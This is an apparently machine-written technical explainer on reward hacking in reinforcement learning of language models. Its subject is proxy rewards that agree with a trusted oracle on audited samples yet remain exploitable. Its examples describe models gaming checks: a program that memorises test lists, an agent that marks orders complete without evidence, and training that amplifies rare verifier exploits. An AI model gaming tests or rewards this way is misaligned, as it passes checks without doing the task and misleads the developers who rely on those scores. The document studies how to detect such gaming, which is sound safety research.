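# When a reward agrees with a trusted reference on every tested case and can still be exploited

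## What does it mean for a reward to agree with an oracle?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Companies that build large language models use it to turn a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems and writes working software.

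In most such training, the reward is a proxy for what developers want. They want correct code or sound medical advice, but the reward has to be something they can compute repeatedly, such as whether some tests pass or what score a cheap-to-run model assigns. So they compare the proxy reward with a judgement they trust more, called the oracle, on a sample of cases. The two can agree on the whole sample even though some output would earn full reward without doing the task, either because the sample included no such output or because the oracle misses the same fault.

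### Policies, rewards and verifiers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The thermostat measures a room's temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action) and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature fluctuates. Through much trial and error, training makes the actions that brought reward more probable.

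The setup is simpler for a language model. The state is a prompt x, the action is the whole answer y, and the model receives one reward r(x, y) after the answer is complete. The policy π(y | x) is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers. Training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over prompts and the policy's answers to them.

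Most developers do this with policy-gradient methods. The algorithm samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes answers that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. If two of eight answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, computes the average over the answers to a single prompt. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many training runs also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a statistical distance between the two models, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

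The reward can come from a model or a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks each answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. Lambert recounts that Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, applied RLVR to about 10,000 prompts. RLVR was then the main method used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to reason.

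The checks behind "verifiable" rewards are imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewards for mathematics typically ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete. The training objective cannot correct for these flaws. When the reward is 1 or 0, the objective is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) note in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this probability does not distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one the verifier accepts.

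### Why not train on the oracle?

Training uses a reward in place of the oracle mostly because of cost. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, says a training signal should be cheap at scale, reflect what the user wants, and stay reliable when a model is optimised against it. It judges that most existing signals meet two of these criteria. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are cheap and cover more of it, but they can be exploited. Human experts are robust and judge intent well, but they cannot score outputs at the scale of a training run.

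This arrangement, with a cheap score for training and a better one for checking, takes different forms. In coding, visible tests provide the first score and hidden tests the second. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agent may run as often as it likes and hidden tests that it never sees. For a database, the visible tests exercise each type of query separately and the hidden tests combine them. The tests are hidden because they are useful as a check only if nobody trains or searches against them, not because they cost too much to run. If a developer gives them to the agent, they become visible tests and the developer no longer has an oracle.

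For open-ended questions, the reward often comes from a small judge model and the oracle from a panel of stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train models on medical and scientific questions. Each prompt has a checklist, or rubric, and a judge marks the items an answer satisfies. One of the training judges is GPT-4o-mini, and the reference is a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each run on the medical set goes through its 12,519 training prompts five times, for a total of about 62,600 prompts, and several sampled answers to each must be graded against the rubric. The panel needs three frontier-model calls per rubric item, so it grades only the evaluation samples.

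In the oldest of these pairs, from RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model and the oracle is a set of human preference labels. People can label tens of thousands of comparisons in advance, but they cannot grade every new answer the language model produces during training, so the reward model does that instead. Researchers can then measure how well the reward model predicts people's choices by testing it on labels held out from its training.

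### The goal, the oracle and the proxy

In all these pairs, the oracle is still a measurement, and it may capture only part of the intended goal, which is what the designers want from the task. Comparing the proxy with the oracle shows how far apart those two are, but not how far the oracle is from the goal. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a customer list and keeps it private. A program that has memorised the visible test lists will fail hidden tests on other lists. But a program that sorts correctly and also posts the list on a public website will pass both the visible and hidden tests if both check only the order.

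Papers differ in how much they trust the oracle. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures "rather than silently treating it as an oracle". Zhao and colleagues are less cautious than Wahi advises. They equate the hidden-test pass rate with the true objective and interpret a difference of zero between the suites as no hacking, which is only as reliable as the hidden tests. A difference above zero is better evidence of hacking than a difference of zero is of its absence, though it can also arise without any gaming, when features fail to work together.

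The number of exploits found can depend heavily on the choice of oracle. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of automatically generated rubrics, used three oracle judges to examine attack texts in 45 environments. There were 15 exploits when all three judges had to flag one for it to count, 28 by majority vote, and 36 when one judge was enough. The proxy scores and the texts were the same in all three counts.

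An exact oracle is possible if the task is narrow enough. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that explain the decisions of access-control rules. The setting has 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out every minimal set of features that suffices for a decision. The oracle computes an explanation's score exactly, but the researchers still had to choose the formula for how good an explanation is.

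### Five measures of agreement

Take four answers to the same prompt, scored from 0 to 1 by both judgements.

| Answer | Oracle | Proxy | Proxy minus oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |

The mean signed gap is the average of the last column:

mean signed gap = (1/n) Σ (proxyᵢ − oracleᵢ) = 0.6 / 4 = +0.15

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic when this number is positive and pessimistic when it is negative. Errors in opposite directions cancel, as those on B and C do here, so the number can be zero even for a proxy with large errors in both directions.

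Taking the size of each difference first prevents the cancelling:

mean absolute gap = (1/n) Σ |proxyᵢ − oracleᵢ| = 1.2 / 4 = 0.30

The average no longer shows the direction of the errors or how they are spread across answers. A value of 0.30 could reflect four moderate errors or, as here, one answer that accounts for more than half the total. Neither average shows whether the proxy puts the answers in the right order. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so both gaps are as large as the constant even though the ranking is perfect.

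When the verdict is pass or fail, the natural question is how often the proxy passes what the oracle would fail. With a pass mark of 0.5, the oracle fails C and D, and the proxy passes D:

false-positive rate = (proxy passes, oracle fails) / (oracle fails) = 1 / 2

Papers use different denominators for the false-positive rate, so their results are not comparable. With D as the only false positive, the rate is 50% when divided by the two answers that the oracle fails, 25% by all four answers, and 33% by the three that the proxy passes. Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives as a share of all checklist items. For GPT-4o-mini on medical answers, that share is 10.3%, and agreement (82.9%) and false negatives (6.8%) make up the rest. Moya and colleagues track false positives as a share of accepted answers, which they call the hacked share. With any of these denominators, the rate leaves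 out good answers that the proxy rejects and counts a near miss the same as a complete fraud.

Ranking accuracy drops the scores and looks at order. Four answers make six pairs. The proxy orders four of them correctly, ties B with D, and puts D above C, which is wrong:

ranking accuracy = correctly ordered pairs / all labelled pairs = 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67

Shang and colleagues, whose definition of ranking accuracy counts a tie as a miss, say the measure is popular because it needs only labels for which answer is better, and people can supply those without scoring the answers. They object that it treats all misrankings as equally harmful, although an error on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives has little effect on training. Ranking accuracy also ignores the margin between two scores, which affects training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recall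 that under a KL penalty the best policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward model that scores them one point apart produces odds of about 2.7 to 1. A model that scores them three points apart in the same order has the same ranking accuracy but produces odds of about 20 to 1.

Selection error, the measure that Arunkumar and colleagues prefer, is the chance that the proxy picks the worse of two answers whose oracle scores differ. A tie counts as half a mistake, as if a coin decided it:

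selection error = (wrongly ordered pairs + ½ × ties) / pairs with different oracle scores = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25

Selection error counts a tie as half an error, so it differs from one minus ranking accuracy, which would be 0.33. A proxy that gives every answer the same score has a ranking accuracy of 0 and a selection error of 0.5. The measure suits best-of-N selection, where a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, because the mistake there is picking the worse answer. It does not measure how much worse the chosen answer is.

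The gaps make sense only if both judgements use the same scale, as pass rates on two test suites do, or scores from two judges filling in one checklist. A reward model's score and a five-point human rating are on different scales, so the difference between them depends on arbitrary units. Preference data cannot fix this. Lamparth and colleagues note that, under the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the rewards for all responses to a prompt can shift by any constant and still fit the data equally well. The measures based on order are unaffected by such shifts, provided both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

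All five are also averages over the cases someone chose to compare. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of those cases the audit distribution, and distinguish it from the policy-induced distribution, the outputs a trained policy produces. A figure measured on the audit distribution may not hold on the policy-induced distribution.

### Reward hacking, and a problem without a settled name

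An exploit is an output that earns high proxy reward without meeting the intended goal. Reward hacking happens when optimisation finds and favours exploits. In the most cited formal definition, introduced by Skalse and colleagues in 2022 and restated by Moya and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on expected proxy reward but lower on true reward. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and gets a wrong answer accepted 5% of the time, and further training changes these figures to 50% and 40%. Its proxy reward rises from 0.65 to 0.90, even though it is right less often.

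Other definitions of reward hacking use different criteria. *Correlated Proxies* considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and defines hacking as optimisation that breaks that correlation. The Qwen Team uses the term only for false positives that an agent actively seeks out, for instance by retrieving the official fix from the internet, and not for those that result from gaps in the tests. Wahi adds that a fall in true quality is a useful sign of hacking but not a necessary one, because an exploit may have been present from the start or may raise the score without changing quality.

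There is no agreed name for a reward that looks sound when compared with its oracle but can still be exploited. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. It also defines a "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy, so an overgenerous proxy has a negative gap; Wahi's "signed proxy gap" has the opposite sign. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses "preference residual" for proxy minus "gold" reward, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses "proxy-quality gap" for an absolute difference. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) calls the proxy a "weak" reward and the oracle a "strong" verifier. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*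 uses "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but still yields a bad policy. That term is close to the subject here but covers only learned rewards.

No paper appears to use "oracle-proxy gap" for the difference between the two scores. Papers do use "oracle gap", but for the improvement a perfect selector could make by choosing among answers a model has already produced. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports an oracle gap of about three percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) also uses the term for the room to improve selection. A small oracle gap in this sense does not indicate whether a reward is safe to train on.

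## How can the measured gap be zero while an exploit exists?

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. The proxy reward runs each program on 20 fixed lists and returns 1 if every result is right and 0 otherwise. The oracle applies the same rule to those 20 lists plus 10,000 random ones. Before training, the developer samples 1,000 programs from the model and scores each one both ways. Of these, 820 sort correctly and score 1 on both. The other 180 crash, drop repeated numbers or misplace negative ones, and score 0 on both. The measured gap is zero, and the false-positive rate is 0 out of 180.

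The model could also write a program that does not sort. The program stores the 20 fixed lists with their sorted versions, returns the stored answer when the input is one of those lists, and returns any other list unchanged. The proxy gives it 1 and the oracle gives it 0. This exploit was not among the 1,000 programs, so the comparison contains no information about it.

The 20 lists are a good test for the mistakes that the sampled programs make. A program that drops repeated numbers fails on any list with repeats, so a few such lists are enough to catch it. The lookup program passes on the 20 lists that the proxy checks but fails on almost every other list. An untrained model rarely writes such a program, so a sample from that model tests the proxy well against ordinary bugs but very little against lookup tables.

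### Unsampled exploits and shared omissions

Suppose instead that the oracle runs only the same 20 lists as the proxy, perhaps because the developer built both scores from one test file. Even if the lookup program is among the 1,000 sampled, the proxy and the oracle both give it 1, so the measured gap is still zero. Sampling a million programs would not reveal the exploit either, because the two scores would agree on every program.

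The two versions of the story differ in where the error sits. Let goal(x) be the score that output x deserves given what the developer wants. Then the proxy's full error on x splits into two parts:

proxy(x) − goal(x) = [proxy(x) − oracle(x)] + [oracle(x) − goal(x)]

The lookup program should score 0 but the proxy gives it 1, so its full error is 1 in both versions. That error splits into 1 + 0 with the larger oracle and 0 + 1 with the 20-list oracle. Comparing the proxy with the oracle measures only the first bracket, and only on the outputs included in the comparison.

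An unsampled exploit has a large first bracket but lies outside the sample. The oracle would reject it if it were tested. A shared omission has a first bracket of zero even on the exploit itself, because neither score reflects the fault. The same program can be either, depending on the oracle.

Formal definitions of hacking that rely on a reference score have the same limit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) calls a coding solution a hack when its score on the proxy tests is at or above one threshold and its score on a "gold" test suite is at or below another. The lookup program meets that definition under the larger oracle. Under the 20-list oracle, the two scores are always equal, so no program can count as a hack.

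The remedies differ too. Wahi points out that new inputs and independent evaluators solve different problems, because new inputs scored by the same biased evaluator can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on that evaluator everywhere. Both problems occur in the sorting example. Fresh lists expose the lookup program even if the rule for passing stays the same, but detecting the previous section's program, which sorts correctly but publishes the customer list, requires an evaluator that checks more than the order.

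Adding oracles helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The three oracle judges in *ImpossibleRubrics* all read the same reference material ("certificates"), so they would still agree if a certificate were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models.

A developer can also test for a suspected shortcut directly by removing it and scoring again. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) does this for an agent that processes orders. The proxy is the share of submitted orders that are marked complete, and the agent chooses which orders to submit. It can therefore raise the proxy by leaving out unresolved orders or by marking an order complete without evidence. The paper scripts three episodes in which the agent behaves differently but the proxy score and true progress are the same,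 so the gap is the same too. Only a counterfactual proxy, the score recomputed with the suspected exploit repaired, distinguishes them. For the lookup program, the equivalent repair is to replace the 20 lists with 20 new ones. The program's score then falls from 1 to 0, while a real sorting program still scores 1. This test requires the developer to have thought of the shortcut first.

### One equation per policy

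The sorting example is a special case of a general problem, which takes only a little algebra to state. For a fixed prompt, write the difference between the two scores on an output x as

d(x) = proxy(x) − oracle(x)

A policy's gap is its expected proxy reward, Σ π(x) proxy(x), minus its expected oracle reward, Σ π(x) oracle(x):

gap(π) = Σ π(x) d(x)

There is one unknown d(x) for every possible output, and each audited policy with a gap of zero gives one linear equation in those unknowns. With n possible outputs and k audited policies, at least n − k dimensions of d remain free. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^1000 possible programs of 200 tokens, so a thousand audited policies would leave d almost completely undetermined.

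Scoring outputs one at a time gives more information than an average does. Each observation that d(x) = 0 is a separate equation, the same one that auditing a policy that always writes x would give. The 1,000 sorting programs therefore give up to 1,000 equations, one per distinct program, but none of these equations includes the value of d for the lookup program.

A new policy also has a gap of zero if it is a mixture of audited policies, because its gap is the same mixture of their gaps, which are all zero. If its distribution is not a linear combination of the audited ones, some choice of d satisfies every earlier equation and still gives the new policy a gap above zero. Training moves probability towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including outputs that the starting policy almost never produced, so the result is not normally a mixture of audited policies.

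None of this depends on the model giving a single answer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy in a task with many steps as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. The return is linear in these visit counts. For an agent that works through a long task, d therefore becomes a difference between two rewards for each state and action, visit counts replace probabilities, and each audited policy again supplies one equation.

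How far a policy has moved from the audited one is a poor guide to its gap, which depends on whether probability has moved towards the outputs that the proxy overrates. In a three-output example from Wahi, the true reward is 0 everywhere and the proxy is wrong only on the second output, which it scores 1. The starting policy gives each output a probability of one third, so its gap is 0.33. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy, and its gap falls to 0.15. Another, with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but its gap rises to 0.40.

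The discussion so far assumes that nothing is known about d beyond the audit result, but developers usually know more. In the sorting example with the larger oracle, any program that passes the oracle also passes the proxy, so d(x) is never negative and errors cannot cancel. An exact gap of zero would then rule out every exploit that has nonzero probability under the policy. But as Wahi notes, a language model normally assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens, and that includes the lookup program. The exact gap is therefore slightly above zero, perhaps one in ten million, and the gap measured on 1,000 samples will almost always be zero. The next section discusses how many samples it takes to detect such a gap.

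The errors of real proxies also follow patterns. A test suite that handles one bubble sort correctly will very likely handle the next one correctly, so a developer who has checked a thousand programs can reasonably infer something about similar ones. In doing so, the developer assumes that d varies smoothly across similar programs. The measured gap does not test this assumption, which fails for an exploit.

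### When errors cancel

The lookup program only ties with a correct program, since both earn 1 from the proxy. Training might never reach the lookup program if correct programs are easy to find. In the next example, the proxy scores the exploit strictly higher than any other output. The example has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and two proxies. The "crossed" proxy swaps the oracle's scores for A and B, and the "matching" proxy copies them. Both proxies give C the full score of 1.

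| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crossed proxy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Matching proxy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The audited policy gives A and B half the time each and never C. For the crossed proxy, the gap is

½ × (0.6 − 0.4) + ½ × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

This zero depends on the exact mix. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% has a gap of 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.08, so a second policy would have revealed the problem. So would any of the other measures from the previous section, computed on the same two outputs (with a pass mark of 0.5 for the false-positive rate):

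| Measure on A and B | Crossed proxy | Matching proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.2 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Selection error | 1 | 0 |

The crossed proxy always selects the worse of A and B, and its selection error shows this. The matching proxy has a perfect result on every line, and no statistic computed from A and B could distinguish it from the oracle, because the two are equal on those outputs. Yet maximising either proxy gives a policy that always answers C, which has a proxy reward of 1 and an oracle reward of 0, compared with the audited policy's oracle reward of 0.5.

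The first audit of the crossed proxy established only that d(A) + d(B) = 0. If the gap on the 70/30 mix were also zero, d(A) and d(B) would both have to be zero, as they are for the matching proxy. Neither audit gives an equation containing d(C), but auditing a third policy that sometimes answers C would. If that policy answered A, B and C equally often, the matching proxy's gap would be 1/3, and its selection error over the three pairs would be 2/3.

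Cancellation need not be as neat as this. Wahi gives an example with five outputs, two of them rare:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy | Proxy minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

Weighting the last column by the starting probabilities gives a mean gap of −0.008, so the proxy looks accurate on average, or slightly low. It underrates two common outputs a little and overrates two rare ones a lot, and these errors nearly cancel. With a large enough N, best-of-N selection will still pick output 5, whose true reward of 0.10 is below the starting policy's average of 0.31.

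Selection error reveals this only if the sample includes pairs that the proxy misorders. The proxy misorders five of the ten possible pairs, so its selection error across all pairs is 0.5, the same as random guessing. But all five include output 4 or 5, which the starting policy rarely produces. If a developer samples pairs from that policy, the selection error is about 0.06. Selection error can therefore reveal cancellation on common outputs but still be low when the proxy's errors are on rare ones.

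Pooling different prompts can also hide a failure. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as a judge to score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and compared its scores with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers, which many teams would consider acceptable, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) came from differences between prompts, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts get good answers. That agreement doesn't help the judge choose among four answers to one prompt, and when it did so, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved.

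Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different score values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, on a separate set of pairs, the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. So the judge could often identify the better answer, but its scores did not reflect this. A correlation of 0.47 is far from perfect agreement, so this audit did find a problem, but the study shows that an overall figure can be a poor measure of how well a proxy works for the decision a developer will use it to make.

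### Equal rankings, different scales

Under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the margins between rewards as well as their order (see the previous section). Rewards enter the formula for this policy only as r/β, so multiplying them all by a number c has the same effect as dividing β by c, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A reward model with a larger scale therefore has the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

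The matching proxy shows how much this can matter. Suppose the starting policy answers C once in 10,000 times and otherwise splits evenly between A and B, and β is 0.1. The table gives the best policy for the original scores, for doubled scores and for tripled scores.

| Proxy scores for A, B, C | Probability of C after training | Expected oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 1% | 0.57 |
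| 0.8, 1.2, 2 | 37% | 0.38 |
| 1.2, 1.8, 3 | 97% | 0.02 |

The starting policy has an oracle reward of 0.50. Training with the original scores raises it, because most of the probability moves from A to B and the penalty keeps C rare. Training with tripled scores lowers it to nearly zero. Ranking accuracy and selection error are identical in all three rows, whichever pairs a developer tests.

The mean gap would reveal the doubling if the proxy and oracle shared a scale, but preference-trained reward models and their oracles do not, and ranking accuracy is the same with or without it. Some training methods reduce the effect of the doubling. In PPO, another common policy-gradient method, developers often divide rewards by their spread within each batch, which cancels a uniform doubling. The effective strength of the penalty then depends on that spread, which changes with the policy. Best-of-N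 selection is unaffected because it uses only the order of the rewards.

Scale also matters without a KL penalty when rewards add up over a task. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that earns a separate reward for each room it cleans. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1, 1.5 and 2. Both rank the individual rooms in the same order. But if the robot only has time to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, the proxy favors the wrong plan. It gives 2.5 for the attic and bedroom together and 2 for the kitchen, while the true rewards are 2.5 and 3.

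A scale that is too small can instead slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model which ranks every pair correctly can still make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, because training then gets almost no signal. Their bound on the time needed scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. This involves no exploit, but it is another case in which two rewards with the same ranking accuracy lead to different policies.

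Experiments are more reassuring about errors of scale. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models to explain access-control decisions, using a verifier whose copy of the access rules lacked one rule. At the end of training, it scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 below their exact value, a very large gap. The trained models still reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, against 0.838 and 0.905 for models trained on the exact reward. Although its scores were too low, the verifier ranked explanations nearly correctly, and a method that compares answers within a group relies mostly on their ranking. Models trained with a second verifier, which could not tell some related features apart, did almost as well, though one of the two runs lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted. The runs were short, at 150 steps, and used small models, and neither verifier gave a high score to a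 bad explanation that the models could easily reach. In the A, B, C example, the error of scale did harm only because the model could find C.

So a good result can mean several things, and the measurement that would expose the problem depends on which one it is.

| Why the comparison looks clean | Example | What would reveal the problem | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsampled exploit | The lookup program is not among the 1,000 | Scoring other kinds of output with the same oracle, such as programs written to cheat or programs from the trained model | Further statistics on the same 1,000 programs |
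| Shared omission of inputs | Proxy and oracle run the same 20 lists | Running the same programs on new lists | More programs scored on the 20 lists |
| Shared omission of a requirement | Neither score checks whether the program publishes the list | An evaluator that checks for it | More programs or more lists |
| Cancelling errors | The crossed proxy on an even mix of A and B | Mean absolute gap or selection error on the same outputs | A larger sample of the same mix |
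| Agreement mostly between prompts | The GPT-5 judge on Chatbot Arena | Ranking accuracy and tie rate within each prompt | Correlation over all prompts together |
| Same ranking, different scale | The matching proxy with tripled scores | The size of the differences between scores, and the policy trained at the intended β | Ranking accuracy or selection error |

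## Why do more tests of the same kind not rule out an exploit?

Suppose the model in the sorting example writes the lookup program once in every 10,000 attempts. A developer samples 1,000 programs and scores them all with the larger oracle, which would reject a lookup program. The chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905

so about nine such audits in ten find nothing.

A clean sample still limits how common exploits can be. An exploit with probability p stays out of n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean sample:

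p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 clean draws, the limit is about 0.3%, thirty times the actual rate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean draws. Lowering it to 1 in 10 million, the exploit rate suggested in the previous section, takes about 30 million, and the oracle has to score every one.

Training can use far more draws because it needs only the proxy. A run of 100,000 draws produces the lookup program about ten times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000. Even a few appearances can matter, because a GRPO update makes an exploit more likely whenever it scores above its group's average.

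The 3/n rule assumes independent draws, and audits often break this assumption by sampling several answers to each prompt. Suppose an exploit works only on some prompts, and the model uses it whenever it works. Then 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 prompts, count as only 100 independent draws, and a clean result puts an upper bound of about 3% on the share of exploitable prompts.

Reporting only the mean gap makes an exploit even harder to detect. One lookup program among 1,000 raises the mean by 0.001, which nobody would notice in a proxy that also makes ordinary errors.

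### How optimisation amplifies a rare output

Earlier sections used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty without deriving it. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π₀ is the starting policy. Moving a little probability from one output to another changes this total at a rate equal to the difference between the two outputs in r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. At the best policy no such move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

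π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

If the exploit's reward is one unit above that of every other output and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/0.1) = e^10 ≈ 22,026. The odds start at 0.0001 to 0.9999 and end at about 2.2 to 1, so the exploit's probability rises from 0.0001 to 2.2/3.2 ≈ 0.69. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is about 5.7, so the penalty is about 0.1 × 5.7 = 0.57, which is less than the 0.69 gain in reward.

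The result depends heavily on β. The table shows the exploit's final probability for two starting probabilities, with the same lead of one unit.

| β | Exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 | Exploit starts at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.0015% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Rarity gives little protection. An exploit reaches a probability of one half when its lead divided by β equals the natural logarithm of the starting odds against it. This logarithm is 9.2 for an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 and 16.1 for one that starts at 1 in 10 million. The second exploit takes about a thousand times as many samples to find, but training needs a lead only 1.75 times as large to amplify it to the same level. Penalties can be weak in practice. Lamparth and colleagues use a β of 0.02 in one of their training runs, where a lead of 0.2 would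 multiply the odds by 22,026.

The formula describes where the objective is highest, but a real training run may stop well short of that point. Policy-gradient training can directly reinforce an exploit only after sampling it. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in ten million per sample will probably not appear in a run of 100,000 samples unless training on other outputs first makes it more likely.

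The one-unit lead is also a strong assumption, because correct answers earn 1 too under a pass-or-fail verifier. The formula doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards. If the starting model answers correctly 30% of the time and exploits the verifier once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy exploits it only about 0.03% of the time. The same exploit is more dangerous on a harder prompt, where correct answers are even rarer than the exploit. If the starting model is right once in 100,000 attempts, the exploit is ten times as common as a correct answer and stays so. With β at 0.1, the best policy then exploits the verifier 64% of the time and answers correctly 6% of the time.

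### A small average error and a large loss

The same calculation shows why a low average error is weak evidence against an exploit. Suppose a reward model gives every ordinary answer its true value of 0.5, and gives 1.5 to an exploit whose true value is 0. If the exploit starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the mean absolute error is 0.00015. With β at 0.1, training raises the exploit's probability to 0.69, and the expected true value falls from 0.50 to 0.16.

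An audit weights each error by how often the starting policy produces the output, while training changes those weights. Since the proxy is the oracle plus the error d(y), the factor that training applies to an output is

exp(proxy/β) = exp(oracle/β) × exp(d/β)

Overrated outputs get a boost from the second factor, and it grows exponentially with the size of the error.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy is close to the best possible one. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error still produces a policy with large regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises drift from the starting policy.

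If every possible output has a probability of at least m in the test data, and the proxy's mean absolute error is ε, then the absolute errors on any two outputs add up to at most ε/m. The output that the proxy scores highest can therefore be worse than the truly best output by at most ε/m. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, this loss is at most 0.01. With m = 0.0001, the same error allows a loss of up to 1, the whole range of a score between 0 and 1. How low the error must be depends on how well the data covers the rarest output, and for a language model, some outputs are so improbable that no achievable error is low enough.

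### When a flawed proxy still works

Many proxies have errors that do much less harm. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse best-of-N selection when the proxy score P and the oracle score G of each answer follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any such pair can be written as

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

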